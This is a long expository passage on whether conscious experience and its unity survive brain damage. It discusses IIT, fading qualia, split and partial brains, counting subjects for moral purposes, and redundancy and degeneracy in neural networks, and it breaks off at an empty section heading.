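A small network can be robust to errors because its units affect one another. Suppose a network has three units, and at each step every unit switches to the state that most of the three were in at the previous step. If all three are on and an error turns one off, the other two turn it back on at the next step.

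It is also integrated on the early measure. When all three units are on, a majority must have been on a moment ago, which rules out four of the eight possible previous states and gives 1 bit of information. Each unit considered alone has a three in four probability of having been on, which gives only 0.19 bits. The three units separately give 0.57 bits, so integration is 1 − 0.57 = 0.43 bits. A system can therefore be robust without its parts being independent, and the survival of a whole is not evidence against its unity when interaction explains the survival.

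Now suppose one unit dies and stays off. A majority then requires both remaining units to be on, so each comes on only when both were on before. The two units will stay both on or both off if they start that way, so the network can still store either pattern and would pass a simple test of memory.

Its integration has changed, though. If both surviving units are on, the state of the whole system shows that both were on before, which is 2 bits of information. But each unit can now be on only if it was on before, so its state alone also shows its own past completely. The parts give 1 bit each, so integration is 2 − 2 = 0. If both units are off, integration is about 0.25 bits, down from 0.43 when all three worked. In this very small system, the same loss can therefore leave a stored pattern in place and remove much or all of the integration. These figures come from the early measure, and a later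 version of IIT could give different ones.

The physicist Max Tegmark raised a related difficulty in "Consciousness as a State of Matter". He considered Hopfield networks, which can repair a damaged pattern by settling into the nearest stored one. A Hopfield network with 10¹¹ neurons, roughly as many as a human brain, has an enormous number of possible states, but the number of patterns it can store is only roughly proportional to its number of neurons. Tegmark therefore put its integrated information at about 37 bits (log₂ 10¹¹). He found this puzzling because a single conscious experience seems to contain much more information.

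The three-unit network has the same problem on a small scale. It has eight possible states, but only two last because the network corrects the other six as errors. However, Tegmark's figure is a limit on one kind of network and need not apply to the brain. The four heights protect their message much more efficiently, since only half of the list is protection.

### Aaronson's objection and Tononi's reply

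Error-correcting codes also provide the best-known objection to IIT. In *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)* (2014), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described a system that only multiplies a list of *n* numbers by a fixed table of numbers. This amounts to finding the height of a curve at *n* points, much as in a Reed–Solomon code. However one divides the list, each side depends as heavily as possible on the other.

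This mixing was so thorough that every division came out equal after the adjustment for size, so the definition Aaronson was using did not yield a single value of Φ. He solved this by using half the rows of the table twice each. The new system mixes its numbers less, but it has a definite Φ, equal to half of all the information it can hold. With an *n* of about 10¹⁴, which he thought existing computers could manage, Φ would be greater than any plausible value for a human brain. According to IIT, the system would be more conscious than a person, which Aaronson considers absurd. He also argues that the result does not depend on connecting everything to everything, because some other codes mix information almost as well with only a few connections for each output.

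Tononi accepted the conclusion. *Giulio Tononi and Me*, Aaronson's follow-up, quotes Tononi's reply at length and discusses an even simpler system, a large flat grid of XOR gates, which Tononi holds would be conscious. An XOR gate outputs 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they match. By Aaronson's estimate, the Φ of such a grid grows with the square root of the number of gates, so a million gates would have a Φ of around 1,000. The same gates arranged in a single line would have a tiny Φ, however long the line was.

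Tononi defended this by arguing that common sense is a bad test of a scientific theory, since it once seemed obvious that the sun went round the earth. He thinks a theory should be tested against established facts about the brain, such as that consciousness largely survives the removal of the cerebellum but not the removal of the cortex. Aaronson replied that a theory must first get the clear cases right, because they determine what the word "consciousness" means. If a thermometer showed boiling water to be colder than ice, we would not have discovered something about heat. He also noted that Tononi relies on the cerebellum not being conscious. If intuition cannot show that a grid of logic gates lacks experience, it is hard to see how anyone knows that the cerebellum has no experience of its own.

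Aaronson's argument about the cerebellum is strong. Removing the cerebellum could show that the patient's own reported experience does not depend on it, but not that the cerebellum had no separate experience. Tononi could reasonably answer that intuitions about circuits are less trustworthy than intuitions about people, but then he could not also count the cerebellum as a clear success for integrated information theory (IIT).

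Aaronson's objection, however, applies only to the claim that a large Φ is sufficient for consciousness. He allows that it might be one necessary condition among several, and James's twelve men and Tononi's camera support only this weaker claim. If the weaker claim is true, showing that a damaged brain is still highly integrated would not prove that its experience is intact, but finding that the brain had split into parts that no longer interact would be strong evidence that it no longer had one unified experience.

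### The dispute over IIT's standing

Some critics have questioned whether IIT is a scientific theory at all. In September 2023, a group of researchers posted an open letter about a large Cogitate Consortium experiment that had tested IIT's predictions against those of a rival theory. As Zimmer (2025) reported in the *New York Times*, the critics argued that the experiment had not tested the fundamental parts of IIT. They also objected that the theory might imply that even plants are slightly conscious.

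The argument moved to *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025. In *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?*, Klincewicz, Cheng and colleagues (2025) set out the critics' case at more length. Their co-authors include Daniel Dennett, whose account of real patterns is the best support for the pattern view. In *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?*, Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues replied that IIT rests on decades of mathematical and experimental work and makes testable claims. They took the attack as a sign of crisis in the dominant view, which treats consciousness as a matter of computation and function. According to Zimmer, they also wrote that the original letter had "much fervor and little fact". In *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness*, Gomez-Marin and Seth (2025), who were outside the dispute, examined the charge and tried to draw constructive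 lessons for the field.

The complaint about plants is a weak reason to call a theory unscientific, since strange consequences may make it implausible without making it untestable. The complaint about the experiment is more serious, because a theory can correctly predict where in the cortex activity will appear and still be wrong that experience is integrated information. But even if critics are right about IIT, they have not shown that a collection of parts with no effect on one another could share an experience. The argument from the camera does not use Φ, and people accepted versions of it long before anyone defined Φ.

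### Atomist and holist theories

Bayne's *The Phenomenal Field* contrasts atomist and holist theories of consciousness. Atomist theories hold that the brain produces many small experiences, each conscious on its own, and that some further process joins them together. Holist theories hold that nothing is conscious until it belongs to the whole, so there are no separate experiences to join. IIT is holist. Bayne also favours holism, which fits his claim that a person has only one stream of consciousness at a time.

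The neuroscientist Semir Zeki's theory is a clear example of atomism. Zeki holds that different parts of the cortex produce separate "micro-consciousnesses", such as one of colour and one of motion, which are bound together only afterwards. Gidon and colleagues point out that, if so, the visual cortex might still have its own experience of green after the surgeon had cut it out and put it beside the woman.

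Atomists like Zeki think small experiences can exist without the interaction that joins them, so damage to connections could destroy their unity while leaving each one intact. On a holist theory, the same damage affects whether there is an experience at all, and what it is like.

A patient's report may not show which theory is right. Someone who lost colour vision but could still see a bus moving would probably describe its movement in the same words whether the old experience of motion had survived or a new overall experience had replaced it.

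## The views that experience comes in degrees or that one brain holds several subjects

Damage could lessen an experience in more than one way without ending it. Suppose Ana has a bad headache and is listening to the rain. If she stops hearing the rain, her experience has less content. If the headache becomes mild, her experience is less intense. Ana could in principle notice either change. Some philosophers think the experience could also shrink in quantity while the headache and the rain feel exactly as they did before. This idea is easiest to understand through a debate about replacing neurons with silicon chips.

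### Fading qualia

*Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, by the philosopher David Chalmers (1995), contains the best-known argument in that debate. "Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red. Chalmers imagines himself at a basketball game, with bright red and yellow uniforms, shouting fans and a throbbing headache. A surgeon replaces one of his neurons with a chip that responds to every input as the neuron would, then replaces another, and continues until no neurons remain. If the final system, which Chalmers calls Robot, has no experience, then the experience must either disappear suddenly at some step or fade along the way.

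If experience disappeared suddenly as chips replaced neurons, the surgeon could switch a whole field of experience on and off by swapping a single neuron and its chip back and forth. Chalmers points out that no known law of nature behaves like this. If experience faded instead, someone halfway through the replacement, whom Chalmers calls Joe, would see tepid pink where Chalmers saw bright red and feel only a twinge where Chalmers had a headache. But the chips do everything the neurons did, so Joe would still rave about the bright uniforms and complain about his head. He would be rational and attentive, yet wrong about almost everything he was experiencing. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he concludes Robot probably has the same experience as the original person, though he does not claim to have proved it.

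Chalmers's argument depends on preserving function at every step, and simply removing parts does not preserve it. After ordinary damage, a person's judgements can change along with the experience. A patient whose colours have faded can say that red looks washed out, and there is nothing absurd about that. So someone can accept the whole argument and still think that brain damage makes experience fade.

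People also disagree about whether Joe is as absurd as Chalmers thinks. Some patients who have gone blind insist that they can see. The philosopher Ned Block has suggested that Joe does have a malfunction, in his introspection. Chalmers counts Joe as healthy because his functional organisation is normal, but whether that is enough for health is part of the dispute.

In *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen (2024) rejects the choice between experience fading and experience suddenly disappearing. He considers a biological theory on which an experience is a pattern of activity across a whole brain. As chips replace Joe's neurons, it becomes less and less clear whether the system still counts as a brain, much as no particular hair's loss makes a man bald. Midway through the series, there is no fact about whether Joe has the original vivid experience, but he definitely doesn't have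 a duller one. So Joe is never definitely both conscious and badly mistaken about his experience, and it is never true of two neighbouring systems that one has the experience and the next lacks it.

Other philosophers think that vague words have exact boundaries that nobody can discover, so there would be a last step at which the system was conscious. Mogensen also answers them, using the analogy of someone who writes "Kim is wearing brightly coloured yellow socks" over and over, pressing more lightly each time, until the pencil leaves no mark. The writing gets fainter, but the socks it describes are as bright in the last legible sentence as in the first. A rich experience might similarly keep its content until the activity that carries it is too degraded to carry anything.

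The comparison helps the pattern view when damage weakens everything evenly, but not when an eraser removes the word "yellow", because the sentence is still legible but gives less information about the socks.

Mogensen's answer also has to work if the surgeon replaces all the visual neurons first. If the remaining neurons had experiences of their own, Joe would then hear the crowd but see nothing, without noticing. To avoid this, Mogensen assumes that the parts of a brain have no experience except as parts of a whole pattern. He considers this assumption the weakest point of his case, and atomists like Zeki would reject it.

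Mogensen argues that, under this assumption, people who go blind after a brain injury can still experience sound, because their remaining neurons form a new overall pattern, made entirely of living tissue, that lacks visual information. In Joe's case, the overall pattern still includes visual information, but silicon carries part of it. On this theory, the injured person definitely has an experience with less content, while it may be unclear whether Joe has any experience at all.

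### The partial brain

Jacques Mallah's *The partial brain thought experiment* describes a case between replacement and ordinary removal. A surgeon removes part of a brain without replacing it, but equipment at the cut edge sends the remaining part exactly the signals the missing part would have sent, so the remaining neurons fire just as they would have in an intact brain. The surgeon then repeats this with larger and larger parts.

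Mallah thinks that as the brain shrinks, consciousness could neither vanish suddenly nor stay the same, and concludes that it becomes more and more partial. He illustrates this with someone adding 23 and 45. The intact brain works out that the answer is 68 and that there was no need to carry a one. After the surgery, the part that handles the tens still works out that 2 and 4 make 6, and has the thought that there was nothing to carry. But it knows nothing about 3 and 5 making 8, and has no way to tell that anything is missing.

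The equipment has to supply only whether to carry a one to the tens column. Of the 100 possible pairs of final digits, 55 add up to less than ten, and all 55 produce the same signal, "nothing to carry". The remaining part can therefore work perfectly without the information that the missing part had. This is a good reason to doubt that normal functioning in one part of a brain shows that an experience elsewhere has survived.

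Mallah was replying to Mark Bishop, who had adapted the fading qualia argument. Bishop imagined replacing the parts of a conscious machine with dummies that run through a fixed sequence of states, whatever their inputs. If experience survived this, it could not depend on what the parts would have done with other inputs. Mallah answered that a dummy is no better than a missing part with faked signals, so each replacement removes some of the machine's consciousness.

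Mallah also treats the case as evidence against Chalmers, because a partial brain that has lost its visual system but kept the part that forms beliefs about experience will believe that it sees. Chalmers could reply that this error is much less surprising in a partial brain, which has lost a whole visual system, than in Joe, who has lost no function. Mallah's argument requires some experience to remain in the surviving part, which atomists can easily accept. On a holist theory, the surviving part might have a new, smaller experience, or none if experience requires a real whole and faked signals are not enough.

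### Less of the same experience

In *Quantity of experience* (2006), the philosopher Nick Bostrom begins by asking whether making an exact duplicate of a brain in severe pain would result in two pains or still only one. He thinks there would be two, because otherwise making the copy would do no harm. The universe may also well be infinite, in which case every possible state of a human brain probably occurs somewhere already. If identical brains shared one experience, nobody in such a universe could ever cause a new pain.

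He then asks when one experience becomes two. He assumes that a computer running the right program would be conscious, and imagines splitting all its wires and other components lengthwise. Drawing an imaginary plane down the middle changes nothing. Inserting a thin sheet of insulation along that plane leaves two computers running the same program side by side, and moving them apart afterwards doesn't create another experience. He concludes that the second experience must begin when the insulation goes in. The insulation doesn't change how the current flows, but it allows each half to keep running without the other.

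Suppose each component of the computer has a twin, and their outputs merge before reaching the next pair. Bostrom holds that this computer has only one experience, because each duplicated stretch is too small to support an experience. On his view, losing one component from each pair would not reduce the quantity of experience. But if the duplicated stretches grew until there were two complete and independent circuits, there would be two experiences. Losing one circuit would then halve the quantity of experience, although the surviving experience would be unchanged. The machine's behaviour would also be unchanged, so performance tests could not distinguish this loss from the first.

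Bostrom also argues that the quantity of experience need not be a whole number. Suppose each step of a program that produces an experience relies on a component that gives the correct output only 99% of the time. The chance of 1,000 correct steps in a row is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. In such a lucky run, the machine goes through the same states as a reliable one. This remains true of lucky runs as the components become less reliable, even when their outputs are pure chance. A reliable machine has the experience and a random one doesn't, but he thinks it implausible that the experience stops at some exact level of reliability. Its content cannot fade either, because every lucky run goes through the same states. He concludes that there could be, for example, 0.85 of an experience. There would be less pain in the same sense that there is less pain when one person has a headache than when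 two people do.

If Bostrom is right, Joe's experience could shrink in quantity without any change for Joe to notice. In a version by the philosopher John Searle, by contrast, the patient's field of vision shrinks as the chips go in, and he is horrified to hear his own voice say that he sees a red object. Mogensen objects that if the quality stays the same until the quantity reaches zero, a rich experience still disappears suddenly at the end of the series. But the disappearance need not be a large change. A tank of seawater is just as salty when it is nearly empty, and the last drop can drain away without any jump in the amount of water.

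A more serious difficulty is that the idea of fractional quantity comes from comparing lucky runs, but a patient with unreliable neurons will usually see, think and speak differently, so the content and intensity of their experience will change too. Nobody knows how to detect a change in quantity alone. Such a change could still matter morally, which is why the Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda Draft 3* includes the question of whether pains of the same intensity could differ in their degree of consciousness.

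### Cutting the fibres one at a time

About 200 million nerve fibres join the brain's two hemispheres through the corpus callosum, and smaller bundles join them lower down. If a surgeon cut all of these fibres one at a time, and there was one unified experience at the start and two separate ones at the end, which cut would have produced the second?

Thomas Nagel and Michael Lockwood used similar cases of gradual division, and Luke Roelofs imagined the reverse, in which two brains are joined one connection at a time. In *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn’t Always Be a Determinate Whole*, Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025) set out four options for such a series. The number of subjects could stay the same throughout, there could never be any subjects, the number could jump at a particular connection, or there could be a stretch in which no whole number is definitely right. They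 think the first two options require extreme views, and that it is implausible for one tiny connection to make the difference between one subject and two, which leaves the fourth option.

They too quickly dismiss the view that the number of subjects in a single brain stays constant when the fibres between its hemispheres are cut. Someone could hold that each hemisphere had its own experience all along, and that the cut only stopped the two from communicating. They would also have to deny that the whole brain was a further subject, but they would not have to think that everything in the universe is conscious.

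Schwitzgebel and Nelson use two imaginary pairs of aliens to show what an intermediate case could be like. The first pair share a scrap of brain tissue and one experience, the faint sound of a distant motor, but each alien also has a million experiences of its own. These are clearly two subjects. The second pair share a million experiences, but the experience of a green dot on the left is not unified with that of a red dot on the right, although each is unified with all the other experiences. That looks like one subject with a very slight division. If the first pair's brains slowly fused until they were like the second pair's, there would be no obvious point at which two subjects became one.

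This is possible only if a sound can be unified with a smell, and the smell with a taste, without the sound being unified with the taste. Bayne and many others reject this, partly because nobody can imagine what it would be like. Schwitzgebel and Nelson reply that it is unfair to demand that we imagine it, because people who imagine all three bring them together in one experience and so cannot picture them only partly unified.

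Another reply to the continuity argument is that gradual physical changes sometimes have sudden effects. Water freezes at zero degrees, and a beam snaps under too much load. Schwitzgebel and Nelson answer that these changes have intermediate stages when examined closely. Chalmers similarly argues that even when a small cause has a very large effect, the effect passes through intermediate values. A change that took only a millionth of the cutting process would look instantaneous, but it would still be spread over 200 fibres.

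These answers work for quantities, such as the brightness of a colour, but not for everything that depends on quantities. Vote counts change by one at a time, but a single vote can decide a close election. The number of subjects in a brain could also depend on which of several quantities is largest, and integrated information theory (IIT) implies that it does. Under its exclusion rule, when systems overlap, only the one with the most integrated information (Φ) is conscious.

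Suppose, with invented figures, that each hemisphere has a Φ of 40 throughout the surgery. The whole brain starts with a Φ of 100 and loses 1 for every 2 million fibres cut, so it reaches zero when all 200 million are cut. Cutting 120 million fibres brings the whole brain's Φ down to 40, the same as each hemisphere's. Cutting one more makes it lower than theirs, and one subject becomes two.

Gradual change therefore doesn't prove that the number of subjects changes gradually. But a defender of a sharp boundary has to explain what measure the brain's parts are compared on, and why only the part that scores highest should have experience. Schwitzgebel and Nelson find the sharp boundaries in IIT implausible, because a tiny structural difference could produce a large difference in the number of subjects.

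### Blackmon's argument from one hemisphere

If a hemisphere can be conscious on its own after the last connection is cut, it might have been conscious beforehand too. The philosopher James Blackmon (2016), in *Hemispherectomies and Independently Conscious Brain Regions*, argues that it was. He concentrates on operations that remove or disconnect one hemisphere, usually to treat severe seizures. A simple form of the argument is:

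1. The hemisphere that remains after the operation is conscious.
2. Whether something is conscious depends only on its intrinsic properties, the ones that any exact physical duplicate of it would share.
3. The hemisphere had nearly the same intrinsic properties just before the operation.
4. So it was already conscious then, as part of a larger conscious brain.

Mass is intrinsic in this sense, while location is not. Since the operation could have spared either hemisphere, Blackmon concludes that an ordinary brain has at least three minds, one for each hemisphere and one for the whole.

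Patients are almost certainly conscious afterwards, since some finish college and hold regular jobs. It is less clear that the hemisphere itself is conscious, because it still works with the brainstem and other deep structures. Blackmon rejects the suggestion that the brainstem alone is conscious, because it would make everything the cortex does unconscious, which he finds scientifically unfounded. It would be more reasonable to hold that a hemisphere is conscious only in combination with the brainstem. The argument would then have to be about two overlapping systems, each made up of one hemisphere and the shared brainstem, and there would still be more than one subject.

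The claim that the hemisphere had "nearly the same" properties before is harder to defend. Its tissue may have changed very little, but it no longer receives signals from the other side, so its activity could be very different. Small physical differences can also matter a great deal, as injuries to the upper brainstem show. Even if consciousness depends only on intrinsic properties, only exact duplicates are guaranteed to have the same experience.

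Mallah's procedure would in principle solve this problem. If a surgeon removed one hemisphere and equipment sent the other all the signals it would normally have received, the remaining hemisphere would behave exactly as before. If it were then conscious on its own, and consciousness were intrinsic, it must also have been conscious when it was part of the whole brain. But nobody has done this, and real patients show only what a hemisphere can do without those signals.

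In his own version, Blackmon tries to avoid this gap by starting from what it is like to lose a hemisphere. He holds that experiencing the loss requires first experiencing interaction with the other hemisphere and then its absence, just as someone can discover that a wallet is missing only if they had it before. The lost hemisphere cannot have both experiences, so the surviving one must have been conscious throughout.

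Blackmon (2021), in *Integrated Information Theory, Intrinsicality, and Overlapping Conscious Systems*, applies the same reasoning to the Wada test. In this test, doctors inject a barbiturate into an artery to put one hemisphere to sleep for a few minutes while they test the other. The drug usually reaches only two of the three main arteries on that side, so parts of the hemisphere may stay awake. Blackmon quotes a patient who said "I had no words" and felt that every word was on the tip of the tongue while the left side was asleep. He thinks that the part of the brain that noticed this must have been conscious before the injection.

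A critic can say instead that there was only ever one conscious system, which shrank into the waking hemisphere and expanded again when the drug wore off. Blackmon replies that the waking hemisphere would then either have false memories of being conscious or remember what it was like to be something else, the whole brain. The second possibility is not so strange, because the hemisphere was part of the brain when those memories formed and could keep its share of them. So the patient's memories don't show that the hemisphere had its own experience before the injection.

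A critic could also resist the conclusion by denying that consciousness is intrinsic. If someone cuts a candle in two, each half becomes a candle, though neither was a separate candle before and the wax has hardly changed. Perhaps a hemisphere likewise becomes a subject because it is no longer part of a larger one. Blackmon could fairly answer that how people use the word "candle" partly determines whether half a candle counts as one, but word use doesn't determine whether a hemisphere feels pain. The critic therefore needs a theory of why being part of something larger would stop the hemisphere from feeling anything.

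### The problem of the many and the exclusion rule

Blackmon's reasoning also applies to much smaller losses. People lose neurons all the time and remain conscious, so every part of an intact brain that leaves out just one neuron should be conscious too. With 86 billion neurons, this gives 86 billion overlapping subjects. Leaving out two neurons at a time gives another 3.7 × 10²¹. Blackmon accepts that a brain holds many billions of minds.

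This is a version of what the philosopher Peter Unger called the problem of the many. A cloud has no exact edge, so many slightly different collections of droplets could equally well be the cloud. The result is harmless for clouds, but Unger found it very disturbing that a vast number of individuals might be tasting his chocolate. To avoid this, he turned to substance dualism, the view that the mind is a separate, non-physical thing.

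Nagel had a related worry about divided brains. Surgeons could in principle separate sight, hearing and speech within one hemisphere, so he asked where we should stop counting minds. Blackmon answers that nobody knows how much brain is enough for a mind, but that this was already true when people counted only one. He also argues that introspection can't settle the matter, because if a brain contained many subjects, each might sincerely report that it was the only one.

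The philosopher David Lewis suggested that we can count nearly identical clouds as one for ordinary purposes. The same seems reasonable for two brain parts that differ by a single neuron. But it wouldn't let us count the two hemispheres as one subject, because they share almost no tissue.

IIT's exclusion rule eliminates the extra subjects more thoroughly, provided that the whole brain has the highest Φ. Tononi defends the rule on grounds of simplicity, since the extra subjects would make no further difference.

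Blackmon objects that the rule makes consciousness depend on comparisons with other things, so something could stop being conscious only because something else changed. Suppose a region of Ana's brain belongs to a larger system with a higher Φ, so by the exclusion rule the region is not conscious. Now suppose engineers build an exact physical copy of the region and connect it to simple devices that send it the same signals at the same times. If this copy is not part of any system with a higher Φ, it is conscious. The region and its copy are physically identical and do exactly the same things, but only the copy is conscious.

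The philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch instead thinks IIT can keep both exclusion and intrinsic consciousness if it gives up the idea that consciousness consists of more basic properties. Blackmon replies that this doesn't help, because which systems are conscious would still depend on comparisons. His objection is strong if consciousness is intrinsic, as many people assume. But without the exclusion rule, IIT would have to accept a huge number of overlapping subjects and would lose its exact count of subjects in a gradually dividing brain.

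Blackmon tries to make overlapping subjects seem less strange by comparing consciousness with mass. A brain has mass, and so does each hemisphere, and nobody asks which of them really has it. The comparison is useful, but it also suggests caution in adding subjects up. If Ana's brain weighs 1,300 grams and each half weighs 650, the whole and its halves together still amount to only 1,300 grams.

### Counting for moral purposes

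The same point leads to a reply to the idea that a headache would matter billions of times more if billions of overlapping subjects had it. If they all share one pain, adding it up separately for each subject counts it billions of times. According to Schwitzgebel and Nelson, Roelofs is among the philosophers who argue that distinct subjects can share the same individual experience, and also holds that every collection of concrete things is a conscious subject in Schwitzgebel and Nelson's sense. If subjects can share experiences in this way, the number of subjects is a poor guide to how much suffering there is.

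Bostrom's test for duplication gives a similar result for subjects that differ by only a neuron or two. They depend on almost exactly the same circuits and could not run independently, so they don't provide many separate copies of a pain. The double-counting reply is weaker for the two hemispheres, because if each produced its own pain using its own tissue, there would be two pains to count.

In 2022, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares ways of helping people and animals, considered whether donors should act on the possibility that brains contain conscious subsystems. Human brains might contain more of them than animal brains, which seems to be a reason to favour humans when dividing money between the two. The organisation argued against changing priorities on this basis. It gave the hypothesis a low probability and pointed out that if humans had conscious subsystems,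 animals probably would too. Theories that make such subsystems likely also tend to make consciousness in small invertebrates more likely, which could shift priorities towards animals.

Those are good reasons not to redirect donations, but they don't settle what to think about a particular patient. Some operations disconnect a hemisphere and leave it alive inside the skull. Blackmon worries that this could leave a conscious subject permanently cut off from the world and unable to act. He does not oppose the operations, which can greatly improve patients' lives, and he hopes that the hemispheres involved are too damaged to have much experience. But if one of them had its own experience, the double-counting reply would give no reason to ignore it.

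Schwitzgebel and Nelson doubt that a system always contains a definite number of subjects. They define a subject as a bundle of experiences that are all unified with one another and with nothing outside the bundle. If unity can be partial or vague, the number of bundles can be indefinite. They imagine an artificial system made up of a large computer in orbit and 200 robots on the ground, each with its own processor. The system may be a single subject if its parts are closely connected, or 201 subjects if they are barely connected. For cases in between, choosing the halfway number, 101, could be misleading because it would suggest 101 separate individuals like ordinary people.

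They are more cautious about fractions such as 7/8 of a subject, since it isn't obvious what would make a system exactly that much of a subject. Bostrom can at least tie his fractions to the reliability of the components. Neither proposal provides a method for measuring a human patient. Moral rules that give each subject one share of concern would be hard to apply to a brain whose hemispheres were only partly connected. A doctor could still have good reason to relieve the patient's pain without knowing how many subjects were feeling it.

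## How networks keep working after losing units, and when they fail

A network may keep working after a loss because it has spare copies of what it lost, because many units each contributed a little, because the surviving units pull its activity back towards a stored pattern, or because a different part can do the same job. It may also keep working because the lost units did very little. The output hardly changes in any of these cases, but they leave the network in very different conditions.

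Ay and Krakauer, who study robustness in biological networks, measure both how much a node contributed before they knocked it out and how much the network's function changes without it. A small change shows robustness only if the node had contributed a lot, since losing a node that did little would have little effect anyway.

### Copies and averages

Suppose a machine has three copies of a circuit that answers yes or no. Each copy is wrong 10% of the time, and the machine gives whichever answer at least two copies agree on. If the copies fail independently, the machine is wrong only when two or three of them are wrong together, which has a probability of

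3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

If three copies of a component each fail independently 10% of the time, a majority vote among them fails 2.8% of the time. Shared causes of failure weaken this protection. If a faulty power supply makes all three copies fail together 2% of the time, and each copy still fails 10% of the time overall, the vote is wrong about 3.9% of the time.

If one copy fails permanently, the machine is right only when both of the others are. Its failure rate rises to 19%, nearly double that of a single circuit. It still answers correctly about four times in five, so the change could easily go unnoticed in a short test.

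A network can also tolerate losses by averaging. Suppose many neurons each give a rough estimate of how fast a ball is moving, and a later neuron averages them. If there are *N* neurons with independent errors of typical size σ, the error of the average is σ/√*N*. Losing 20% of the neurons multiplies this error by 1/√0.8, so it rises by only 12%. Losing half raises it by 41%. No other neuron takes over from the lost ones, and the survivors need not affect one another, just as the photodiodes in a camera don't. The neuron that does the averaging is less dispensable, since there may be only one.

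Real neurons often share inputs, so their errors are partly the same, and averaging cannot remove the shared part. If the correlation between any two neurons' errors is ρ, the variance of the average (the square of its typical error) is

σ² [(1 − ρ)/*N* + ρ]

With ρ = 0.1 this gives:

| Neurons | Variance of the average, in units of σ² |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1900 |
| 100 | 0.1090 |
| 500 | 0.1018 |
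| 1,000 | 0.1009 |

Cutting the number of neurons from 1,000 to 500 raises the variance by less than 1%, whereas it would double if the neurons' errors were independent. The loss has little effect because most of the neurons contributed little. Increasing their number from 100 to 1,000 had reduced the variance by only about 7%.

This weakens one argument for the pattern view. If half the neurons in some region died and the patient could still judge speed accurately, the reason might be only that a few hundred neurons were enough for the task. The result therefore would not establish that the judgement belonged to a pattern that did not depend on particular neurons. The neurons that added almost nothing to the judgement of speed could also have carried other information, which a test of speed would not detect.

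### Restoring a stored pattern

In a Hopfield network, every unit connects to every other, and the units correct one another. Each unit is either +1 or −1. The weight between two units is the number of stored patterns in which they match minus the number in which they differ. At each step, a unit adds up its weighted inputs, as in the rose network, and takes the sign of the total.

Sixteen units in a 4 by 4 grid, with black for +1 and white for −1, can store three pictures: one with the top half black, one with the first and third rows black, and one with the left half black. When the grid shows one of these pictures, each unit's total input is 13 in the direction of its correct color. Each wrong square among the other units reduces this by at most 6. With two wrong squares, the total is still at least 1 in the correct direction, so the network corrects both in a single step.

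In that example the picture is damaged but the network is intact. Kulakov, Zwoliński and Reeve (2015), in *Fault Tolerance in Distributed Neural Computing*, warn against confusing tolerance of bad input with tolerance of broken parts. A missing unit sends nothing, which reduces the total at any other unit by at most 3. The network can therefore lose any four of its sixteen units, and the remaining twelve will still hold their share of all three pictures.

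But losing even one unit makes the network worse at correcting errors. Suppose the second unit in the top row is missing, and the grid shows the first picture with the last two squares of the bottom row wrongly black. At the next step those two squares correctly turn white, but the top left corner wrongly turns white too, and the network needs another step to correct it. Testing only whether the network can hold its pictures would not reveal this.

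The network keeps working after losing units because it stores fewer pictures than it can hold. If it stored only one picture, the total at each unit would be 15 and each missing unit would lower that total by 1. Even two remaining units would keep each other in the correct state, although two squares would show very little of the picture. As the network stores more pictures, it tolerates fewer losses. Kulakov and colleagues cite an earlier finding that Hopfield networks can tolerate losing up to 40% of their units, but that figure depends on how much the network stores.

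### Different parts that do the same job

Tononi, Sporns and Edelman (1999), in *Measures of degeneracy and redundancy in biological networks*, set out to measure degeneracy separately from redundancy. Their method uses mutual information (MI), the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. As *Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks* explains, they average the information that groups of parts share with the system's output. For *n* parts, the two measures are

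Redundancy = Σ MI(each part alone; output) − MI(all parts; output)

Degeneracy = Σₖ [average MI(*k* parts; output) − (*k*/*n*) × MI(all parts; output)]

where *k* runs from 1 to *n*. Degeneracy is high when small groups of parts reveal more about the output than their share of the total.

Suppose three parts each carry two yes-or-no facts that appear in the output. The parts could all carry the same two facts, overlapping pairs drawn from three facts (the first and second, the second and third, the third and first), or six separate facts.

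| What the parts carry | Facts known from one part | From two | From all three | Redundancy | Degeneracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same two facts | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Overlapping pairs | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Separate facts | 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The first two arrangements keep all their facts after losing any one part, and they have the same degeneracy score. But the overlapping parts achieve this with less redundancy and carry three facts instead of two. Their drawback is that losing a second part removes one of the three facts.

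Tononi and his co-authors also found that degeneracy is linked to complexity, which in their sense requires parts that are both specialised and connected. According to the review *Degeneracy*, making their model networks more degenerate always made them much more complex. Complexity was low when neurons fired independently or all fired together. Degenerate networks, like the three-unit majority network, are therefore robust even though their parts are not independent.

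The neuroscientist Eve Marder studied the best-known biological example, a small circuit in crabs and lobsters that produces a regular rhythm. In computer models, very different combinations of ion channels (the pores that let charge into and out of a neuron) and synapse strengths produced the same rhythm. In real animals, the properties of these neurons varied two- to threefold between individuals, yet the circuit worked consistently in all of them. Mizusaki and O'Donnell (2021) review this evidence in *Neural circuit function redundancy in brain disorders*, though they use "redundancy" for what this report calls degeneracy.

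Circuits that produce the same rhythm under normal conditions can differ in what makes them fail, so one may stop working in conditions that another tolerates. Individual animals may differ in how well their circuits cope with changes in temperature, acidity or the chemicals that regulate neurons.

Two losses can also cancel out. Mizusaki and O'Donnell describe a study of mice with mutations linked to autism, in which the excitatory and inhibitory signals to certain neurons were both weaker than normal. In one strain, excitation was about 35% of normal and inhibition 15%, but the neurons' overall response to stimulation was unchanged, so measuring only that response would have missed both losses.

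Delahunt, Maia and Kutz (2018), in *Built to Last*, found a similar effect in a computer model of the circuit that moths use to recognise smells. When injury weakened both excitatory and inhibitory neurons, the losses partly offset each other. The model could also recover through learning. Five more puffs of a smell fully restored its average response if the injury affected less than 25% of the neurons in the antennae, or less than 8% of the neurons that carry the processed signal onward. Adding inhibitory neurons raised the second limit to about 30%, but also made smells harder to distinguish from background activity.

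Most of these simulated injuries weakened the signals that neurons passed on rather than deleting the neurons. Delahunt and colleagues found that simple deletion had different effects, and warn that it may be a poor substitute for natural injury. Researchers who delete parts of artificial networks can control exactly what they remove, but the results may not match the effects of a blow to the head.

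### Random and targeted removal

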